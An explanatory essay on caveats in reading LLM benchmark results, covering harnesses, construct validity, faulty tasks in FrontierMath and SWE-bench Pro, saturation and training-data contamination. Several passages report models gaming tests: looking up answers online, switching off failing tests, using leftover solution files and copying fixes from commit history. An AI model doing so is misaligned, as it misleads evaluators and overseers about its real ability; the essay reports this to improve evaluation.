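# Caveats to apply when assessing rapid progress in large language models

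## What a claim of rapid progress rests on

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on huge collections of text and code to produce text and code. New models appear every few months, often with a claim that they far surpass the previous ones. Such claims rest mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

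Benchmark testing predates large language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech-transcription benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. Funding dried up, and interest returned only in 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

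Benchmark scores are rising quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up by 3 September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, at about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, though the later figure is for a corrected set of problems.

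Models at the top of such tables are called frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given date. The date matters because the top model keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models.

### How a score comes about

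One example is the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and an issue, which is a report of something to fix, and then changes the code. A grader runs the project's test suite and passes the attempt only if the tests that had been failing now succeed and no others break. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, models went from 40% to more than 80% on this benchmark in a year.

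A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To open files, run commands and try again after an error, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Many sources call this a "scaffold" instead. Developers call a model that works this way over many steps an agent. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together.

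The harness can shift the result substantially. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports that changing the harness alone shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model's developer may see a larger effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it and another that condensed long histories.

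Other testing choices are easier to overlook. Epoch AI compared four widely used code packages for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions, and found four different wordings of the instructions and three default settings for the randomness of the answers. Evaluators also usually reach the model through a company that runs it on its servers. In Epoch AI's experiment, some of these companies returned errors or incomplete answers, which counted as wrong.

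Finally, a model's score depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts at a task. They often allow several attempts because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a model has a 75% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, a headline may correctly report any of three scores. The model scores 75% by the average attempt, about 42% (0.75³) if a task counts as solved only when all three attempts succeed, and about 98% (1 − 0.25³) if one success in three is enough.

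### From the score to the world

People read a score on the 500 problems as evidence of an ability, such as programming. They expect that ability to lead to useful work, and the work to have effects in the world, such as cheaper software or fewer jobs for programmers. A caveat is a reason to think that a particular link among these three may fail.

A benchmark score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, since nobody can observe an ability directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract qualities indirectly, and those qualities have no definite unit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its successful display. A model may have an ability and fail to show it, for instance because the instructions confused it. It may also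 score well without having the ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives examples in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): models have looked up benchmark answers online, switched off tests that their code failed, or found solution files left in the test environment.

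Even a genuine score fits more than one description of the ability behind it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. One could call this ability "general legal reasoning", or only "answering legal questions from supplied texts". Both descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for something that requires a search for the current law. Adding more questions of the same kind to the test would not show which description is right.

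A test may leave out some of what useful work requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automated tests in controlled conditions often overestimate the practical value of AI systems. It cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A grader that only runs tests would have passed that code. It helps to distinguish demonstrated capability, which is what a model has done at least once under test conditions, from deployed capability, which is what it does reliably for people in their ordinary work.

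The last link, from work to effects, depends largely on things other than the model. A company that writes code faster may not finish its products sooner if its staff spend the time saved checking the code, or if writing code was not what delayed the products. Reynolds notes that human review can reduce one kind of error while adding delay or leading people to trust the system too much.

Separate evidence for each link may not support the whole chain. Reynolds shows this with hypothetical figures. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Suppose also that the product's search misses a decisive precedent on 20% of requests, and that the lawyers check only the citations in front of them. Both findings may be sound, but a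 fifth of the finished memos would have a serious defect that neither study would have revealed, because neither tested for omissions.

Predicting the final memo from a benchmark score can fail even when the two studies cover the same systems and requests. Reviewers might catch 90% of defects on average. But if high-scoring systems mostly err by omitting a case, which is hard to spot, and low-scoring systems by inventing one, which is easy to spot, reviewers will catch less than 90% of the best systems' defects. The prediction requires P(Z | D, B), the probability that the final memo is in state Z given a draft in state D and a benchmark score B. The review study provides only P(Z | D), the probability given the draft alone.

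Something close to the first case has happened with legal research tools. Sellers claimed in their advertising that the tools were free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited by Reynolds, found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

### Level, comparison and pace

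People who speak of rapid progress may be making any of three kinds of claim, and the checks differ.

A claim about level is a claim that a model can do a particular task, such as solving a certain kind of problem or writing a certain kind of program. Supporting it requires a test of that ability, answers the model could not have seen beforehand, and a statement of the conditions, including the number of attempts. It does not require comparison with a second model. One success may be enough to show that something is possible, but it takes many to show that a user can rely on it.

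A comparative claim is that a model beats its predecessor or a rival. Faults that affect both models equally matter less here. If 5% of the tasks are so badly made that no correct solution can pass, both models lose those points and the gap between them hardly changes. Other faults affect one model more than the other, so the main thing to check is the conditions under which each was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model, but allows instructions and settings to differ where the aim is to see each model at its best. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce.

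A claim about pace, such as that ability doubles every few months or that progress is speeding up, needs results from several dates on one scale, and any doubt about the individual results applies to the claim too. The choice of benchmark is especially important here. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that some benchmarks consist of tasks chosen because the leading models at the time found them hard. This makes those models' scores artificially low, so later models seem to have improved more than they have. A benchmark can also hide progress once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores then level off whether or not progress continues.

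### What to ask of a caveat

A benchmark result usually has some value even when there are many objections to it. To weigh each objection, it helps to ask which link in the argument it weakens, whether it pushes the result up or down, and by how much.

A caveat about one link in the argument does not affect the others, so it matters which link it applies to. Some working code needed tidying up before a project could use it, which is a reason to doubt the link between ability and useful work but does not make the test score wrong.

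A caveat can mean that a model's score is too low as well as too high. Leaked answers make a score too high. But Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. A model might write a correct script and still fail, which would make its score too low. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

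The direction of the bias can also depend on the kind of claim. The badly made tasks in the example above make the level look too low, leave the comparison roughly unchanged, and flatten the trend as models approach 95%, the highest possible score.

Caveats of the same kind can differ greatly in size. When Epoch AI varied the prompt wording and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so small a test. On tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points depending on which software interface the evaluator used to reach its model. Both caveats concern test settings, but only the second is large enough to overturn most comparisons between rival models. Where nobody has measured the size of an effect, it is better to widen the range of plausible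 scores than to discard the score.

### An invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model solves 74% of 500 coding tasks, up from its predecessor's 70%, and concludes that AI programming is improving fast.

The announcement runs all three kinds of claim together. The 74% is a level, the four points over the predecessor are a comparison, and "improving fast" is a statement about pace. There is also a quiet step from "coding tasks" to "programming", which includes working out what a customer wants and looking after old code for years. Before accepting the announcement, a reader would need to know:

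- what the 500 tasks ask for, how closely they resemble the work of programmers, and whether the grader ever rejects correct solutions or accepts bad ones;
- whether the tasks or their solutions were public before the company trained either model;
- whether both models had the same harness, the same number of attempts and the same computing budget, and whether both took all 500 tasks (OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because of technical trouble);
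- whether a gap of 20 tasks is more than two runs of one model might produce;
- whether anyone outside the company has obtained similar scores;
- how much time passed between the two models, what earlier models scored, and what "fast" is in comparison with;
- whether programmers who use the new model get more usable work done;
- whether the test showed each model at its best.

Some of the answers could strengthen the claim. For example, if faulty tasks limit the highest possible score to 76%, the new model gained four of the six points available above its predecessor's score.

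## Checking that the test measures the ability claimed

A check of the invented company's announcement would begin with its 500 coding tasks. The four steps are to name the ability claimed, list what the tasks leave out, confirm that the questions and answers are sound, and see how close the scores are to the maximum.

### Naming the ability

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which is abstract. The number of linear-algebra questions from a textbook that a model answers correctly is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. They imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They regard the claim that it can also answer the textbook questions as a small step, because the problems have much in common.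 The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs far more evidence, because human reasoning also draws on common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

In general, the further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. A score that doesn't show that a model reasons like an expert may still show that it can answer textbook questions, so narrowing a claim is worth trying before rejecting it.

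Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability in question. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Three of its parts matter most here.

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students sit it without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would solve the same kinds of problem with large numbers.

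A test has criterion validity if its results agree with a measure that people already trust. To check the claim that Olympiad problems measure reasoning in general, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest testing whether models that solve them also do well on common-sense reasoning benchmarks.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance, and FrontierMath is an early example of a failed prediction. OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on it, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician expected o3 to win a gold medal easily at the Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, points out that the related model o3-mini scored 32% with the help of a programming tool but was far below that standard. Other models did reach gold-medal level later that year, as Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, but it was a mistake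 to expect this of o3 and o3-mini because of their FrontierMath scores.

### What the tasks leave out

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which predates today's chatbots, Raji and colleagues criticised claims of general ability based on success at particular tasks. Bean and colleagues build on that paper's definition of a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key.

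Bean and colleagues reviewed how well published benchmarks make this connection. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Almost all of the 445 had a weakness in at least one area.

Many of the weaknesses begin with how the ability is defined. 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability combined several skills, so a single score could hide a serious gap in one of them.

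The choice of tasks is another problem. Complete real-world tasks appeared in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the speakers in a fictional conversation believe. Researchers took all of their tasks from easily obtained datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their tasks in another 27.0%. Many benchmarks (42.6%) reused material from earlier ones.

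Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. About a third (32.4%) compared the results with a human baseline, and 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting.

A vague definition makes it harder to know what a score is evidence of, but it doesn't change the score, so none of these percentages is the size of an error in a score. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review stops in 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the benchmarks behind this year's announcements need checking one by one.

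Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks. Readers can use the same list to question an existing one:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** The definition should state what it excludes, and the benchmark should measure any component skills separately.
2. **Measure only that phenomenon.** In 21.1% of the benchmarks, some answers had to follow a set format, so a model could know the answer and fail on the formatting.
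3. **Choose representative tasks.** Random sampling from a clearly defined range of tasks is better than using whatever is available.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** The authors should explain what they changed and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for contamination**, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Keeping some tasks secret helps.
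6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Every main score needs an estimate of its uncertainty.
7. **Analyse the errors.** If models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, the benchmark needs changing.
8. **Justify the validity of the benchmark.** This includes explaining why the tasks are relevant to real uses and how the results relate to those of similar benchmarks.

GSM8K does fairly well on this list. The GSM8K paper introduces new problems, explains what they are for and reports results over several runs. But the problems require reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and nobody measured the two separately. The paper also does not analyse the errors, and contamination has probably raised scores over time. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning.

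### Whether the questions and answers are sound

A well-chosen task is useless if its stored answer is wrong. On FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if that answer matches the stored one and none otherwise. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct solution fails. A wrong solution could also gain a point by matching a wrong stored answer, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

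In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, an update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

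Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore made models look worse than they were, but left comparisons between them mostly intact.

The effect on pace is harder to judge, because the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% on the old set of problems to 97.6% on the new one. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if the early model had also solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and received no credit for them, it would have had at most 15 of the 43 remaining problems right, or 35%. Most of the rise must therefore have come from better models or better test conditions.

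SWE-bench Pro has faults that push scores in both directions. Like SWE-bench Verified, it takes tasks from real software projects and grades the code with tests the model cannot see. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which contamination had made unreliable. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of the 731 public tasks.

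OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision; this review judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, and the total was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It sorts the faults into four kinds, which affect scores differently:

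| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the instructions do not mention, so working code fails | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompts | The instructions omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompts | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Usually lowers it |
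| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so incomplete code passes | Raises it |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt. The instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of low coverage. The task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so code that still required one would have passed.

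Faults that lower scores were more common in OpenAI's audit than faults that raise them. In 9.4% of all tasks, low coverage was the problem the engineers identified most often, and the agent-assisted review identified it as the problem in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter that chose the 286 tasks relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that lets bad code through produces no failure to investigate. The LessWrong post, which examined 100 tasks chosen at random, found many tests that barely checked the required feature.

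### How models reached 80.3%

OpenAI reports that scores on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which seems to contradict the audit. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agent-assisted count, or 105 by the engineers' count.

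Low-coverage tests are easy to pass, which explains part of the difference. But they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks on the lower count and 69 on the higher one, too few to account for all of it. The model must also have passed tasks whose main fault tends to make good code fail.

That is possible because a broken task can still have a solution that passes. A test may require a particular name for a piece of code, and a model may use that name because it fits the rest of the project. A commenter on the LessWrong post who audited the whole benchmark puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. If that is right, a model that passed every other task and none of these would score between 76% and 85%.

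A model can also pass a strict test by copying the original developers' solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had found solutions in the projects' commit history, the record of past changes to the code. Such copying may raise scores by a large amount. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This 14-point drop compares with the 57-point rise that OpenAI reports, although the two figures come from different test conditions.

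Another study, by the company Datacurve, estimated how often the grader for SWE-bench Pro was wrong. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from the benchmark, then had a language model judge whether each solution worked. The grader had rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

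These rates would distort the scores of weak and strong models differently. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, its expected score is 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*). A model that solves 20% of the tasks would score 22%, while one that solves 90% would score 69%. A real gain of 70 points would look like 47, so a benchmark with this many faults could make progress seem slower than it was.

But Datacurve's figures are rough. The company makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, and its sample was only 30 tasks. The rates cannot apply equally to every model, since even a perfect model would then score only 76%, below the 80.3% that OpenAI reports. For instance, the tests would reject fewer correct solutions from a model that copies the developers' code, because they fit that code.

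The choice of coding test also changed the order of the models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Replacing SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73, but correcting the errors in FrontierMath left the rankings on that test largely unchanged. A comparison of coding models based on SWE-bench Pro needs support from another test, and the 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro is a poor estimate of the share of such tasks a model can solve.

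### How near the scores are to the ceiling

A benchmark with sound questions may still be saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are no larger than chance could produce and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again.

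Because faulty tasks can put the ceiling below 100%, it makes sense to look for them before deciding how much room for improvement remains.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They divided the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

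R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to chance error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were very highly saturated (at least 0.9).

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how one estimates the chance error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* tasks as if it had only √*n*. For a test of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their method gives an index of 0.85, which counts as highly saturated. Using the full 500 tasks in the formula gives 0.02, which counts as low. When they used the full number of tasks on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore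 better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. Five models stuck near 30% could receive as high an index as five models near 98%. A reader has to look at the scores to tell which has happened.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks with more tasks had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the standard error, which is smaller when there are more tasks. They can also detect smaller differences between models.

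If a saturated benchmark is valid and its ceiling is genuine, the top models have mastered what it tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. The 97.6% result corresponds to 40 of those 41. This is strong evidence that the model can solve problems of this kind. But a score this close to the ceiling gives only a lower bound on ability, so it is almost useless for comparing the model with a better one, which could score only one problem higher, or for judging whether progress has since sped up.

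### What correlated scores can support

The faults of any one benchmark may matter little. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so the tests may all reflect a common underlying ability.

Models' scores on different tasks do correlate. Kearns describes a study by Burnell and colleagues (2023), which compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models, with a single factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation in scores. They called this factor "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor that psychologists have proposed for human intelligence.

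A factor in this sense is an unobserved quantity that helps explain why several scores rise and fall together. The basic equation is *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a language model's list of benchmark scores and *f* is its list of underlying abilities. *L* describes how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* covers everything peculiar to one test, such as confusing instructions. Across many tests, these peculiarities tend to cancel out, which supports combining benchmarks into one score per model, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

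Faults in different benchmarks cancel out only if they are independent of one another. If most benchmarks use the same question format, or if developers train models on material that resembles all of them, scores can rise together without an equal rise in the ability people care about.

A common factor also does not show which ability the tests measure. Kearns explains this with two requirements from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with geography quizzes as with other mathematics benchmarks, the scores are evidence of some general quality, not of a separate mathematical ability.

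Kearns argues that this general quality is largely a stand-in for a model's size. Larger language models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on different tests correlate, just as shoe size and reading scores correlate among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the logarithm of model size and the factor that explained the most variation in scores. The evidence from Ilić and Gignac is weaker, since size explained only 25% of the variation in their general factor.

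To separate size from ability, Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores. He fitted it to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The dominant factor disappeared. His model fitted the data better than the standard factor model and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that uses scaling laws. But the data come from multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so they may not describe today's frontier models, which often work through long tasks with tools.

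Even if size explains the common factor, larger models may really be better at most things, so the correlations can support a claim that models have improved broadly. They are weaker evidence for comparing two frontier models, because a correlation across models of very different sizes may be much lower among a few large ones. A claim that a model has improved at mathematics in particular needs several sound mathematics benchmarks on which its scores have risen more than on tests of other subjects.

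## Checking whether the model had seen the answers

A sound test can still mislead if its questions were in the model's training data. This contamination usually raises a score, and it distorts a comparison when one model was trained on more of the test than the other. It can also make progress look faster than it is. Copies and discussions of a public benchmark accumulate online, so newer models have probably been trained on more of it than older ones.

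### How the answers get in

The simplest way for a benchmark's answers to enter the training data is as an exact copy. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. The web also has paraphrases and translations of the questions, and people discuss them in blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions. Some developers also train on tasks built to resemble a test, or even on the test itself.

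*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the ways answers can reach a model by the remedies that fail to block them. Keeping the questions secret stops only copies and paraphrases. A model may still have trained on the published case reports that experts used to write a secret medical test. A model can answer a prediction question from memory once its training data includes the outcome. New questions may follow a template that the model has seen thousands of times. A model with tools can also find the answer during the test, so evaluators have to check the records of each run.

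A score can rise even when no test question has entered the training data. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) point out in *ConStat* that developers may try many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a benchmark.

### Memorising an answer and practising a type of question

Dekoninck and colleagues grade contamination by how far the extra performance it produces carries over. In the worst case, the gain disappears when the wording changes. In some milder cases, it survives rewording but not new questions of the same kind, so a model that has memorised an answer may fail when someone changes the numbers. In others, it extends to new questions of a type the model has practised, but not to other benchmarks that test the same ability.

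In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of memorising alone. He created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing piece. The right value depended on an invented code, so programming skill could not reveal it. He then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks.

The models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, which is what guessing would produce. On tasks whose answers they had seen, they scored 28% to 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Most of the gain remained after rewording. But the models still got most of these questions wrong, even though each answer had appeared 64 times in the training data. Finding a question in the training data therefore doesn't show how much its presence there raised the score.

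Whether training a model on tasks like those in the test is a fault depends on what the company claims. Training on thousands of bugs from Python projects is a reasonable way to make a model that can fix such bugs. But if the company claims that the model has become better at reasoning in general, practice on puzzles like those in the test could also explain its score.

### Near-duplicates in real training data

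Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for this kind of practice material in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They call a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. They call training on such examples "soft contamination".

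The search covered about 260 GB of text, made up of a 1% sample of the data from the model's first, general stage of training and all the data from the later stages. Software converted every passage and test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the passages closest to each question. For two programming benchmarks, language models checked up to 100 of these passages per question in each of five datasets and judged which were duplicates of the question.

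Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The search found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles based on short stories. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

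The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces result. In a random sample of close matches to MBPP questions, about 40% were duplicates, far too many to be mistakes by the judge. For CodeForces, each question had hundreds of comparisons, so a few mistakes could noticeably raise the share of questions with "at least one" duplicate. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces questions. But the researchers left out 99% of the general training data, so they must have missed some duplicates.

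To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the unseen half as on the half used for training. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, stayed near 28%. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the improvement spread within the benchmark but not beyond it.

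Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the training examples, so Olmo 3 may have gained partly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered scores by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests a real improvement at short programming tasks.

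The last experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They mixed duplicates of half the MuSR questions into ordinary training data at that rate for each question. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse.

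Ten points is enough to reverse many comparisons between models, but it would be wrong to subtract it from every score, because the rate comes from simple exercises that resemble much ordinary code. Harder tests may have far fewer duplicates.

### How to detect contamination

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches miss most rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied developers' published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

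Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can search the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and a substantial part of the wording. This shows that the questions were available, but not that any model trained on them. The paper's estimate that contamination added 3 to 5 points to scores comes from a formula with a fixed multiplier, not from a measurement.

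A second method requires only the ability to put questions to the model. The tester hides one of the wrong options in a test question, tells the model which option is correct, and asks for the hidden text. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for reproducing a wrong option word for word. The six models that Reddy M and Karmakar tested reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time on average.

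The headline figure of 72.5% is weaker evidence because it includes partial matches and cases where the model filled in a missing word in the question, which a good reader can often guess. A model can even produce an exact match without having seen the question. For example, if the visible options are "both", "only the first" and "only the second", the hidden one is probably "neither". The method can also miss a model that learned the right answer but not the wording.

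A third method is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. GSM1k, for example, is a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8K. A model that does much worse on the new set was probably trained on material from the old one. This method also requires only the ability to run the model, but somebody has to write the new questions, and a small difference in difficulty can look like contamination.

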